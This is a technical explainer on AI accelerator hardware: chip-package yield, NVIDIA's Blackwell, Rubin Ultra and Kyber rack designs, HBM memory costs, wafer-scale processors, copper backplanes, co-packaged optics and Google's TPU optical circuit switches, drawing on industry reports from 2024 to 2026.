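Yield, the share of finished packages that work, falls as the number of parts in each package grows, because a package needs all its parts. Suppose the assembler attaches each part successfully 99% of the time. A package with two compute dies and eight memory stacks needs ten successes, so its yield is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. With four dies and 16 stacks, the yield is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If the success rate per part is 97%, the two yields are 74% and 54%. Manufacturers test dies before assembly to avoid using bad ones, but a failure during assembly can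 ruin all the good parts already attached. Two small packages therefore waste less silicon than one large package with the same contents.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one warped interposer can break many connections. Warping also gets worse with size, so the larger package would probably have a lower success rate per part.

### The Blackwell redesign of 2024

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, was the first to use CoWoS-L in large numbers. On 4 August 2024, Patel, Chu and Nishball reported that packaging problems were limiting Blackwell's supply and would reduce shipments into 2025. The silicon dies, bridges, interposer and substrate expanded by different amounts, which caused warping. The bridges also had to be placed precisely to carry 10 TB/s between the two compute dies.

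Patel and colleagues reported a rumour that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges, along with the top wiring layers and connection points of the compute die, and that this was a main cause of a delay of several months. They also described a shortage of factory capacity. TSMC had built up production of the older interposers and was converting one plant and building another to make the new type.

On 28 August 2024, NVIDIA told investors that it had changed the Blackwell GPU's mask, the pattern used to print the die, to improve production yield. In October, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a design flaw had lowered the yield and that the fault was entirely NVIDIA's. The company thus confirmed low yield and a redesign of the die, which fits the rumour about its wiring layers, but did not confirm that warping was the cause.

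According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA planned a fallback version with one compute die and four memory stacks, which could use the older silicon interposer. This simpler package would have had 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, half that of the two-die chip and less than that of the previous-generation H200.

### The four-die Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA planned to double the package again in 2027. According to 3dtested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, Rubin Ultra was to have four compute dies and 16 memory stacks, with 1 TB of memory and about 32 TB/s of bandwidth, and to draw 3.6 kilowatts. AI Gossip (2026), an investor news feed, put the package's size at 7.5 to 8 reticles. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible because a package with half the contents needs a little over three reticles.

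The first reports that NVIDIA was moving away from a four-die Rubin Ultra came in spring 2026. On 1 April, TrendForce (2026), citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, wrote that foundry planning was for a two-die version and that the number of wafers TSMC would process had not changed. On 30 June, SemiAnalysis posted that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die design. Shilov (2026) wrote that the reported reason was concern about manufacturing. Long Yue (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, cited an industry analyst who said more specifically that with four dies in a square, the substrate bent in several directions and the dies no longer made full contact with it.

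NVIDIA did not comment on the June report. In July it denied that its next rack, Kyber, would slip to 2028 and said its product roadmap was unchanged, as Li (2026) reports in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. The denial was about the rack, so it doesn't settle how many dies the package will have. The cancellation remains unconfirmed. Accounts of it are consistent, but some may come from the same suppliers.

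Its effect on performance is also in dispute. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports SemiAnalysis's view that the remaining two-die chip has roughly half the real-world compute of the original. Wccftech wrote that nothing would be lost, because NVIDIA would mount two of the smaller packages together on a board. Both can be right, since the first claim is about a single package and the second is about a whole board. However, Blackwell's two dies exchange data at 10 TB/s inside the package, while NVLink gives each Rubin GPU 3 TB/s. If the paired packages communicate over NVLink, a link that would have been inside the package becomes several times slower.

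### Faster memory and its price

The most direct remedy for the memory wall is better HBM. Each HBM4 stack has twice as many data lines as a stack of the previous generation, and manufacturers can also raise the speed of each line, though that speed is harder to guarantee in advance. NVIDIA first announced Rubin with a memory bandwidth of 13 TB/s, at 6.4 gigabits per second per line. By September 2025 it had raised the speed to 10 gigabits per second per line and the total to 20.5 TB/s, and in January 2026 it announced 22 TB/s. The current specification is 19.2 TB/s, or about 9.4 gigabits per second per line.

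The last of these changes did not affect the arithmetic rating, so the intensity Rubin needs rose from 795 to 911 FLOP per byte. The total bandwidth of an eight-GPU server version fell more, by 26%, from 176 to 130 TB/s, according to PCWPlus (2026), a Hungarian computing magazine.

HBM was already the most expensive component in the package of Blackwell's successor, the GB300, according to *Another Giant Leap*. The research firm Bernstein has since warned of HBM4 prices tripling to $53 per gigabyte and Vera Rubin racks costing $9.1 million, in a story linked from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. At $53 per gigabyte, the memory would cost about $15,000 for one Rubin GPU and $1.1 million for a rack.

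Memory supply is now affecting package designs. In August 2026, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory because of an HBM shortage. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight.

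With the same memory dies, a shorter stack holds a third less data but has the same number of data lines, so it can keep its full bandwidth. It is also easier to make, because each extra layer adds another chance of a bad bond. But if a shortage of parts led to shorter stacks, large models would need more GPUs to hold them, and those GPUs would have to communicate more.

### Larger interposers, panels and stacked dies

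TSMC plans to keep enlarging its packages. The next size after 3.3 reticles is 5.5 reticles, with up to 12 memory stacks on a substrate 100 mm square, according to 3dtested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors*. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects to offer 14-reticle packages by 2029, with 24 stacks of HBM5E, two generations beyond HBM4.

A square interposer of 14 reticles is about 110 mm on each side. Only three fit on a standard round 300 mm wafer, which leaves nearly half of the wafer unused. TSMC is therefore developing rectangular panels. The first are planned to measure 310 × 310 mm, and later ones 515 × 510 mm or more. A 515 × 510 mm panel has 3.7 times the area of a wafer and holds 16 of these interposers, over five times as many. Long Yue gives late 2028 to the first half of 2029 as the target for volume production, which is too late for a Rubin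 Ultra in 2027. Switching to panels also doesn't by itself stop a large package from warping.

Stacking compute dies vertically also fits more silicon into a package, and it shortens the wires between dies and keeps the interposer smaller. TSMC expects packages with 24 stacked compute chiplets (small dies designed to work together) by 2029. The bottom die can overheat because its heat has to escape through the die above it, and the top die has to get its power through the one below. Stacking makes the most sense for parts that use little power, such as memory caches, and is harder for the arithmetic units that need the cached data.

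### Using memory elsewhere in the rack

An accelerator can also use memory outside its package. In a Vera Rubin rack, each CPU has up to 1.5 TB of the cheaper memory that laptops use, which it shares with two GPUs, and the 72 GPUs have 20.7 TB of HBM between them. Pooling this memory solves the capacity problem but not the bandwidth problem. The link between a CPU and its two GPUs carries 0.9 TB/s in each direction, while the HBM of those GPUs delivers 38.5 TB/s, more than 40 times as much.

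How much the slower reads from CPU memory matter depends on how often the chip needs the data. A training job uses the optimizer's running averages only once per step, and reading 500 GB of them from CPU memory takes about 0.6 seconds, a small part of a 20-second step. In decode, the chip needs every parameter for every token. Reading a 70 GB model takes 3.6 milliseconds from a Rubin GPU's own memory and 78 milliseconds from the CPU's.

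Reading another GPU's HBM over NVLink is faster, at 1.5 TB/s in each direction, but still much slower than reading local memory. Expert parallelism therefore moves the tokens instead of the parameters. A token's intermediate results take up several kilobytes, whereas an expert takes up many megabytes.

### Separate chips for the two phases of inference

Prefill and decode need such different hardware that one chip can't suit both. Rubin CPX was NVIDIA's attempt at a chip for prefill. It paired 20,000 TFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic with only 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it had to perform 10,000 FLOP per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. That takes only 2,500 prompt tokens, because each byte holds two 4-bit parameters, which together require 4 FLOP per token. Patel and colleagues estimated that the chip's memory would cost a fifth as much as Rubin's. The chip also needed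 no interposer.

Rubin CPX is not among the five racks in NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin line-up. The company now offers racks of Groq 3 chips, which specialise in the other phase and work alongside Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the GPU, the CPU and Groq 3 as each serving a different part of the work. NVIDIA projects that adding the Groq 3 racks will give up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models, but this figure is for favourable cases.

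Groq 3 keeps its data in memory on the processor die, which is much faster than HBM but takes up space that arithmetic units could use. Each chip holds only about 500 MB, so a trillion parameters at one byte each would fill about 2,000 chips.

Splitting the phases has two drawbacks. The system has to send each conversation's cache from the prefill hardware to the decode hardware, though 1.6 GB takes only 16 milliseconds over a 100 GB/s link. The larger drawback is that an operator has to guess the ratio of long prompts to long answers when buying the racks, and if users' habits change, one kind of chip will be idle.

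### Wafer-scale processors

Cerebras, an American chip company, avoids joining dies by leaving the wafer uncut. Its third-generation processor, from 2024, is a single piece of silicon 215 mm on each side, with about 54 times the area of the reticle limit. TSMC also offers a way to combine dies at the scale of a whole wafer, but Tom's Hardware reports that only Cerebras and Tesla used wafer-level integration for AI as of 2025.

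Cerebras makes its processor out of very small cores so that it can work despite defects. If a wafer has one defect per 10 square centimetres, the processor has about 46 on average, and the chance of a perfect one is practically zero. The processor has about 970,000 cores, each around 0.05 square millimetres, and uses 900,000 of them. A defect usually disables one core. The links between cores can then connect its neighbours to one another and bring a spare into use, so that software can still treat the cores as a complete grid. GPU makers also include spares, but their units are larger. NVIDIA enables 132 of the 144 multiprocessors on the H100's die, and each is over a hundred times the size of a Cerebras core, so a single defect wastes far more silicon.

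The wafer has 44 GB of memory, spread among its cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. That is about 1,000 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, with less than a sixth of its capacity. The high bandwidth makes decode very fast, even for a single user. But a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter needs two wafers, which then have room for only about 11 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs ten wafers.

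Training state is even harder to fit, since the 6.5 TB in the earlier example would fill the memory of about 150 wafers. For training, Cerebras therefore keeps the parameters in memory units outside the processor and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time, while the intermediate results stay on the wafer. The roofline then depends on the bandwidth of the external link instead of the on-chip memory, and each batch must contain enough tokens to keep the cores busy until the next layer arrives.

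## Wiring many processors into one rack

A model that is too large for one package has to be split across many. Tensor and expert parallelism, two ways of splitting it, exchange data at every layer, and both slow down badly when they run across more than one scale-up domain (a group of processors joined by high-bandwidth links). In most NVIDIA systems that domain was a single server with eight GPUs, until the GB200 NVL72 extended it to a rack of 72.

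### What the larger domain gains

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* measured the benefit in May 2026. The test served DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on the rack and on eight-GPU B200 servers, which use the same generation of GPU. Each GPU in the rack can send 900 GB/s to any other. A GPU in one of the servers can send data that fast only to the other seven, and is limited to 50 GB/s for anything outside the server.

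Each of R1's roughly 60 layers has 256 experts and sends every token to eight of them. This takes two exchanges per layer, or about 120 exchanges per forward pass. If each user receives 125 tokens per second, the system has 8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 microseconds for each exchange and the accompanying arithmetic. The real allowance was somewhat longer, because the software could produce more than one token per pass. Over NVLink, a GPU can start work on the tokens that have arrived while the rest are still in transit. With an eighteenth of the bandwidth, the transfer takes longer than the arithmetic, so the GPU has to wait for data.

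| Tokens per second for each user | Rack, tokens per second per GPU | Servers, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The gain nearly disappears at the slowest and fastest speeds. At the slowest, each GPU serves so many users that it has plenty of arithmetic to do during transfers, and the best layouts on both systems spread the experts over only four GPUs. At the fastest, few users share the machine, and both systems used groups of eight GPUs, which fit inside a server. SemiAnalysis also estimates that the rack costs about 13% more per GPU-hour, so at 25 tokens per second the cost per token was almost the same on both systems.

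The peak of 4.39, at 125 tokens per second, appears to be an interpolation, because the published results include no rack measurement between 91 and 164. The measured points still show a large gain. At 164 tokens per second for each user, the rack produced 1,149 tokens per second per GPU, about twice what the servers produced at the easier speed of 151.

The best layouts on the rack spread the experts over at most 32 GPUs. The test is therefore good evidence for domains larger than eight GPUs, but not for domains larger than 72. Models with more experts, or with longer conversations to store, could use more GPUs.

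### Inside the NVL72

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide, the GB200 rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. The switch trays hold a total of 18 switch chips. Every GPU connects to every switch chip, so a message between any two GPUs passes through exactly one switch.

Each signal travels on a pair of wires with opposite voltages, so that interference affecting both wires cancels out. A GB200 GPU has 36 pairs for sending and 36 for receiving. Each pair carries 200 gigabits per second, which gives the GPU 7.2 terabits, or 900 GB, per second in each direction. With 72 pairs for each of its 72 GPUs, the rack needs 5,184 pairs. They run through a copper backplane at the rear, which NVIDIA builds as a set of cable cartridges with no electronics.

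When a technician slides a tray in, its connectors plug into the backplane at the back of the rack, and the power and coolant fittings join at the same time. A diagram from Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, shows the switch trays in the middle, with ten compute trays above them and eight below. This arrangement keeps the longest cables short.

### Why copper forces the parts together

Copper loses more of a signal as the signalling rate and the distance rise. Two effects cause most of the loss. Fast-changing currents crowd into the surface of the metal, where they meet more resistance. At 50 GHz, roughly the frequency a 200-gigabit signal requires, the current flows in the outer 0.3 micrometres, so even slight roughness matters. The insulation around the copper also absorbs some of the signal's energy as heat. The first effect grows with the square root of the frequency f and the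 second in proportion to it, so

loss in decibels ≈ length × (a√f + bf)

where a and b depend on the materials. Every 10 decibels of loss leaves a tenth of the power. If one metre of cable passes a tenth of the signal's power, two metres pass a hundredth. Doubling the frequency multiplies the loss per metre by between 1.4 and 2, so the same receiver can sit only 50 to 71% as far away. Connectors, and the places where a wire changes layers in a circuit board, reduce the reach further because they reflect part of the signal.

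Optical links reach much further, but they cost more and use more power, and NVIDIA uses copper wherever it reaches. All 72 GPUs therefore have to fit within a metre or two of the switches, along with the equipment to power and cool them.

For the Vera Rubin version of the rack, NVIDIA wanted twice the bandwidth. Doubling the rate on each wire would have shortened the reach, and doubling the number of wires would have required about 10,000 pairs. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes NVIDIA's solution, which is to send signals both ways over the same pair at once. The two signals add together on the wire, so the receiver at each end subtracts a copy of what its own side is sending, leaving the incoming signal. The link fails unless the copy's timing matches very precisely. Engineers had previously used this technique mainly between dies less than 5 mm apart, and NVIDIA extended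 it to a metre or more. The technique doubles each GPU's bandwidth, counting both directions, from 1.8 TB/s in GB200 to the 3.6 TB/s that NVIDIA announced in January 2026.

### New kinds of fault

A dense rack has many connections that can fail. Suppose each of the 5,184 pairs in the backplane has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty after installation. The chance that all of them are good is 0.99999^5184, or 95%, so 5% of racks would have at least one faulty pair. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that would be about 70 racks. With 10,000 pairs per rack, the number of racks with a faulty pair would almost double.

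Finding the bad pair is difficult because a fault in a GPU, a tray connector, a cable or a switch can produce the same errors. A technician can swap a faulty tray as they would a server, but a faulty cable sits in a cartridge that many trays plug into, so replacing it may take the whole rack of 72 GPUs out of service. In a cluster of separate servers, a similar fault would stop only eight GPUs. A broken switch tray also affects the entire rack, because each GPU sends a ninth of its traffic through it.

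As a precaution, operators can run a job on 64 of the 72 GPUs and keep the other eight, or two trays, in reserve. A model with 256 experts can also divide them evenly among 64 GPUs, but not among 72. If each tray has a 1% chance of being out of action at any time, all 18 work 83% of the time, while at least 16 work 99.9% of the time. Keeping two trays in reserve leaves 11% of the rack's computing power idle, and it doesn't help when the fault is in the backplane.

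The GB200's backplane was a serious problem in its first year. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that it was still not very reliable even after extensive burn-in, heavy use that exposes weak parts before customers take over. Operators complained that the tools for diagnosing backplane errors were poor. No one had yet completed a large training run on the racks, partly because the software was also immature. Patel and Nishball urged NVIDIA to make its manufacturing partners run stricter tests before delivery, but they expected the industry to solve the problems fairly quickly.

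In February 2026, Chu and colleagues still described the backplane's cables as a source of failures at scale. NVIDIA kept the same number of cables for Vera Rubin, which suggests it considered the problem manageable. Few failure rates are public, so it is hard to say how much the backplane has improved.

In Vera Rubin, NVIDIA removed almost all the cables inside the trays, which had been the main point of failure when workers assembled GB200. GB200's network chips sat near the back of the tray, and their 200-gigabit signals had to reach ports at the front. A circuit board would have lost too much of the signal over that distance, so NVIDIA used thin cables that scratched easily. Vera Rubin's network chips are at the front, so the long stretch, about half a metre, now carries a slower 64-gigabit signal, which a board made of better materials can handle. Chief executive Jensen Huang said that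 the redesign cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. Chu and colleagues estimate that the rack needs 2.3 times as much high-grade circuit board as its predecessor, but that faster assembly and fewer rejects save more than the extra board costs.

### Kyber and its midplane

NVIDIA designed its next rack, Kyber, to connect 144 GPU packages of the Rubin Ultra generation. In 2025, NVIDIA described Kyber as connecting 576 GPUs because it counted each of the four dies in a package as a GPU. It now counts packages again, so Kyber is called the NVL144. The name NVL576 now refers to a different system, which joins eight racks of the current design with optical links.

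Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe the prototype that Huang showed in March 2026. It has 36 upright compute blades, each with four GPU packages and two CPUs, and 12 switch blades with six switch chips each.

| Rack | GPU packages | Switch chips | Wire pairs from GPUs to switches | 200-gigabit lanes from each GPU to each switch chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 18 | 5,184 | 2 |
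| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 36 | 5,184 | 2 |
| Kyber prototype | 144 | 72 | 10,368 | 1 |

The last column shows why 144 GPUs is a natural limit for this design. A switch chip has 144 lanes, and in Kyber each GPU uses just one of them. To connect more GPUs, NVIDIA would need switch chips with more lanes, a second layer of switches, or a network in which some GPUs have no direct route to each other.

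Kyber replaces the cable backplane with two midplanes, large circuit boards with compute blades plugged into one side and switch blades into the other. A version with cables would need more than 20,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). That figure probably counts single wires, since 10,368 pairs contain 20,736. Counted either way, it is twice as many as in the rack whose backplane had already caused trouble. Kyber still needs short cables inside the switch blades, because the switch chips are too far from the midplane to connect through board wiring.

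The board is extremely hard to make. Tom's Hardware cites trade analyses that describe three 26-layer boards pressed together into one 78-layer board, which covers nearly a square metre and has wires no more than 25 micrometres apart. The impedance of each wire, the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along it, has to stay within 5% of its target. Wherever the impedance changes by 5%, about 2.4% of the signal's voltage is reflected. Because signals travel both ways on the same pair of wires, the reflection of a strong outgoing signal overlaps with a weak incoming one. If the incoming signal has kept 10% of its original voltage, the reflection is nearly a quarter as strong as the incoming signal.

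Yield is also a problem, because one bad connection can ruin a whole midplane, whereas a manufacturer can test cables one at a time and discard the bad ones. In the prototype, each midplane serves 72 GPUs and so carries 5,184 pairs on its GPU side. If one pair in 10,000 were faulty, about 40% of midplanes would have at least one fault.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who examined the prototypes at NVIDIA's conferences, counted about 87,000 connector pins in the 2025 version and worried that inserting blades could bend them. Some machines from the supercomputer maker Cray avoid a midplane by mounting the compute blades at right angles to the switch blades, so that each compute blade crosses every switch blade and can plug into it directly.

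On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. The firm wrote that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled a fallback, the NVL72x2, which would have joined two current racks back to back with copper. Cloud companies had objected to its odd design and to the work of operating two linked cabinets as one machine. SemiAnalysis expected the eight-rack NVL576 to arrive late too, or only in small numbers, because its optical parts were not ready.

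NVIDIA replied the next day, "Our roadmap is intact." It did not answer follow-up questions, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that the statement could refer to the original roadmap or to one NVIDIA had already revised. Ten days after the report, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). NVIDIA does not appear to have given a new shipping date since.

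The delay is likely but unconfirmed. The news stories about it all repeat the same SemiAnalysis thread, so their agreement adds little evidence. But the explanation fits what is known about the board, and NVIDIA avoided saying that Kyber would ship in 2027.

If the report is right, Rubin Ultra's scale-up domain will probably stay at 72 packages in 2027. Long Yue reports that SemiAnalysis thinks this gives AMD's MI500X and a Google TPU a chance to offer larger domains, and expects NVIDIA to compensate by selling more of its current racks. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan thought a delay was unlikely to change NVIDIA's chip plans or its dominance. That seems plausible for models like DeepSeek R1, which used less than half of a 72-GPU rack for its experts. A delay would matter more for models that need a larger domain.

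### AMD's Helios and the UALink standard

AMD's first rack of comparable size, Helios, also connects 72 accelerators, in this case MI455Xs. Together they have 31 TB of HBM, 50% more than a Vera Rubin rack, so a model of a given size can run on fewer chips. The rack is wider than NVIDIA's, which leaves more room for wiring, but Chu and colleagues note that signals may have to travel further across the circuit boards and lose strength on the way.

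AMD and several other companies support UALink, an open standard for scale-up links. Unlike NVIDIA's NVLink, UALink is open to any company that wants to build chips and switches for it, so buyers could in principle combine parts from several suppliers. The standard was not ready in time for Helios. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* reported early in 2026 that the first racks would instead send UALink traffic over Ethernet, and predicted that this would be slower. Astera Labs, which makes connection chips, said that the first systems with true UALink would arrive in volume in 2027.

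The same article reported a SemiAnalysis forecast that manufacturing delays would limit Helios to samples and small volumes in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected mass production, and the first output for real users, only in the second quarter of 2027. Anush Elangovan, an AMD vice-president, called this wrong and said Helios was on target for the second half of 2026. By July, AMD said Helios was in full production, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026).

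AMD appears to have been mostly right. In November, chief executive Lisa Su told analysts that the MI455X had started shipping in volume in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running, and that customers were using them for their latest models. Su was describing her own company to investors, and "first racks" could mean only a few, but her account is hard to reconcile with the research firm's forecast of no real use before spring 2027. The Kyber report came from the same firm, so it should also be treated with some caution.

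## Optical links and optical switches

Because copper reaches only a metre or two, most links that leave a rack are optical. Converting signals to light and back takes power, costs money and adds parts that can fail.

### How an optical link works

In most networks, a pluggable transceiver at each end of the fibre, a small module that slots into the front of a switch or server, converts between electrical signals and light. The electrical signal is distorted as it travels the 15 to 30 cm from the chip to the front panel, so a digital signal processor (DSP) in the transceiver restores it. A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator varies the beam's brightness to match the signal. Fast links use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. At the other end, a photodetector turns the light into a small current, which an amplifier strengthens. A second fibre usually carries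 data the other way.

Glass absorbs very little infrared light. A typical fibre loses about 0.4 decibels per kilometre, which leaves about 90% of the light. The loss barely depends on the data rate, because the light oscillates more than 200 trillion times a second and a signal that changes 100 billion times a second hardly alters that frequency. In copper, the signal itself sets the frequency, so faster signals fade over a shorter distance.

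### Energy, money and faults

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) estimate in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* that an 800-gigabit transceiver uses 16 to 17 watts, or about 20 picojoules per bit. The digital signal processor (DSP) can use about half of that.

These figures explain why NVIDIA uses copper inside its racks. To replace NVLink in a GB200 rack, each GPU would need nine such transceivers, with nine more at the switches. Together they would use nearly 300 watts, on top of the GPU's own 1,200. At roughly $1,000 for a generic 1.6-terabit module, they would also cost about $9,000 per GPU.

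A GPU has much less bandwidth in the scale-out network, but its data may cross several optical links. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* estimates that a data centre with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 pluggable transceivers, or 5.1 per GPU. (Lambda is an American cloud company.) For 100,000 GPUs, that gives

100,000 × 5.1 × 16.5 watts ≈ 8.4 megawatts

Patel and colleagues reach almost the same figure by a different method. They estimate 17 megawatts for 200,000 GPUs, or 4% of the 435 megawatts for all the computing equipment. Half of that 17 megawatts, or 8.5 megawatts, is enough to run about 3,900 more GPUs.

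TechPowerUp (2025) gave a much higher figure of 72 megawatts for 400,000 GPUs, or 18 megawatts per 100,000. This matches six transceivers per GPU at 30 watts each. But 30 watts is closer to what a 1.6-terabit module uses, and a GPU with an 800-gigabit connection needs fewer than six of those, so the lower estimate is more realistic.

Transceivers also account for about 60% of the cost of a three-layer network. The network accounts for 15% of the cost of the cluster, so transceivers make up about 9% of the total.

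Meta found that one common type of transceiver averaged about 550,000 hours between failures. A cluster with 510,000 of them would have a failure nearly every hour. Many link interruptions have no clear cause, and manufacturers find nothing wrong with 80% of the modules that customers return after a link fails.

### Moving the optics beside the chip

Co-packaged optics (CPO) put the modulator and detector in the same package as the switch chip, in a unit called an optical engine. This shortens the electrical path from tens of centimetres to millimetres. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, the loss along that path falls from as much as 22 decibels to about 4. At 4 decibels, about 40% of the signal's power arrives, compared with less than 1% at 22 decibels, so the signal does not need a digital signal processor (DSP).

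Patel and colleagues estimate that the optics in an NVIDIA CPO switch use 4 to 5 watts per 800 gigabits, about a quarter of what a transceiver uses. Meta measured 5.4 watts on a switch from the chip company Broadcom, against about 15 watts for a transceiver.

CPO reduces a cluster's total power only slightly because the servers use most of it. In Patel and colleagues' model, CPO cuts the power of a three-layer network by 23%, but the power of the whole cluster by only 2%. The cluster's saving rises to 4% if switches with more ports allow the operator to remove a layer. Two layers of 512-port switches can connect 131,072 GPUs, compared with 8,192 for 128-port switches.

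The total cost of the cluster falls by 3 to 7%. The optical parts of one CPO switch cost about half as much as the transceivers they replace, but the switch maker's profit margin could make them more expensive for the buyer.

Reliability may be a better reason to switch. Meta ran 15 Broadcom switches for about 11 months and found an average of 2.6 million hours between failures, nearly five times as long as for transceivers. NVIDIA claims 15 times the reliability for its own switches. Meta's figure is more convincing because Meta is a customer, though it tested the switches in a laboratory. Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours of testing, but its director of optical infrastructure, Drew Alduino, said the company needed longer-term results to determine the failure rate, according to Converge Digest.

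### Why co-packaged optics are hard to make and repair

The part of a fibre that carries light is about 9 micrometres wide, and a machine has to align it with an even narrower channel on the chip. In edge coupling, the fibre meets the side of the chip. This loses little light, but the edge has room for only one row of fibres. In grating coupling, light enters from above through a pattern of fine ridges that bends it into the channel. This allows several rows of fibres and less exact alignment, but it loses more light and works over a narrower range of wavelengths. NVIDIA and TSMC prefer grating coupling.

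CPO packages have the same yield problem as other large packages. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X switch package measures 110 mm on each side and has 36 optical engines. If each engine had a 99% chance of successful attachment, only 70% of packages would work. NVIDIA tests the engines first and attaches the fibres at the end with a detachable connector. It claims this guarantees a yield of 100%, but testing beforehand can't prevent damage during assembly.

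Heat shortens the life of lasers, which are already among the parts most likely to fail. Most designs therefore keep the lasers in removable modules away from the switch chip. NVIDIA's 144-port switch has 18 of these modules, each supplying eight ports. But light is lost at every connection on the way to the optical engine, so the lasers must be more powerful, which makes them produce more heat.

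The optical engines are harder to replace. A technician can unplug a bad transceiver, which usually affects only one link, whereas a bad engine could disable many ports or even the whole switch. Alduino told a 2025 summit that Meta was still working out whether a failed port would mean losing the switch, according to Converge Digest.

### In use between racks, postponed within them

Scale-out switches with CPO are now in use. In November 2026, Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs in Quebec with NVIDIA's CPO switches. In Lambda's tests, latency was 3.8% lower than with pluggable optics at rack scale and 10.1% lower at the largest scale tested (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The optics ran at 36°C instead of 51°C. By Lambda's estimates, a cluster of this size needs 216 switches and saves about 0.66 megawatts.

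That is still a small number of switches. In June, *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026) reported that inconsistent yields had raised fears of further delay. By November, NVIDIA said its plans were on schedule, but Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, wrote that yield, test equipment and the bonding of optical dies to electronic ones still limited production.

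Some companies are choosing near-packaged optics as an intermediate step. The optical engine sits on a separate base close to the chip, and a technician can detach it. Analysts expect near-packaged optics to sell in volume until the end of the decade, according to James (2026) in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground*.

Scale-up links stand to gain more from CPO, because they carry much more data. Optics would also let builders spread a scale-up domain over several racks instead of packing ever more power and heat into one. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced that its Rubin Ultra generation would keep copper within the rack and use CPO only between the eight racks of the NVL576. Some observers had hoped that NVIDIA would use CPO inside the Kyber rack for this generation. Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA to build few NVL576 systems, mainly for testing.

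NVIDIA plans for the following generation, Feynman, to join eight Kyber racks into a domain of 1,152 GPUs. Huang said that this system would be "all CPO", but NVIDIA's technical blog mentions optics only between the racks. Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain inside the racks because so many optical engines would be expensive and difficult to make.

### Switching light with mirrors

An ordinary switch converts incoming light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet out through another transceiver. An optical circuit switch uses tiny tilting mirrors to reflect the beam from one fibre into another, without reading the packets. It needs no transceivers, and its mirrors work at any data rate, so an operator can keep the switch when the links get faster.

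However, each fibre can connect to only one other at a time, and the mirrors take milliseconds to move. A 100 GB/s link could carry 100 MB in one millisecond, so redirecting the light for each message would waste too much time. Engineers normally set the mirrors before a job starts and leave them in place.

### Google's TPU pods

Google has used these switches in its training machines since TPU v4 in 2021. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The building block is a 4×4×4 cube of 64 chips that fits in one rack. Each chip has six links, one for each direction in three dimensions. Links inside the cube are electrical, and the 16 links that leave each of its six faces are optical.

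Matching links from opposite faces of a cube go to the same optical switch, so the cube's 96 optical links connect to 48 switches. Google sets the switches' mirrors to join cubes into a torus, a grid in which the last chip in each row is linked back to the first. A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 TPU generation, has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips, with 1.77 petabytes of HBM. Google's newer TPU 8t also uses optical circuit switching, according to *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026).

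This layout needs relatively few optical parts. The cube has 96 optical links, or 1.5 per chip, while each GPU in the GPU example needed about five transceivers of the same 800-gigabit bandwidth. The saving matters because *TPU v4* (2023) reports that an optical link cost more than ten times as much as an electrical one.

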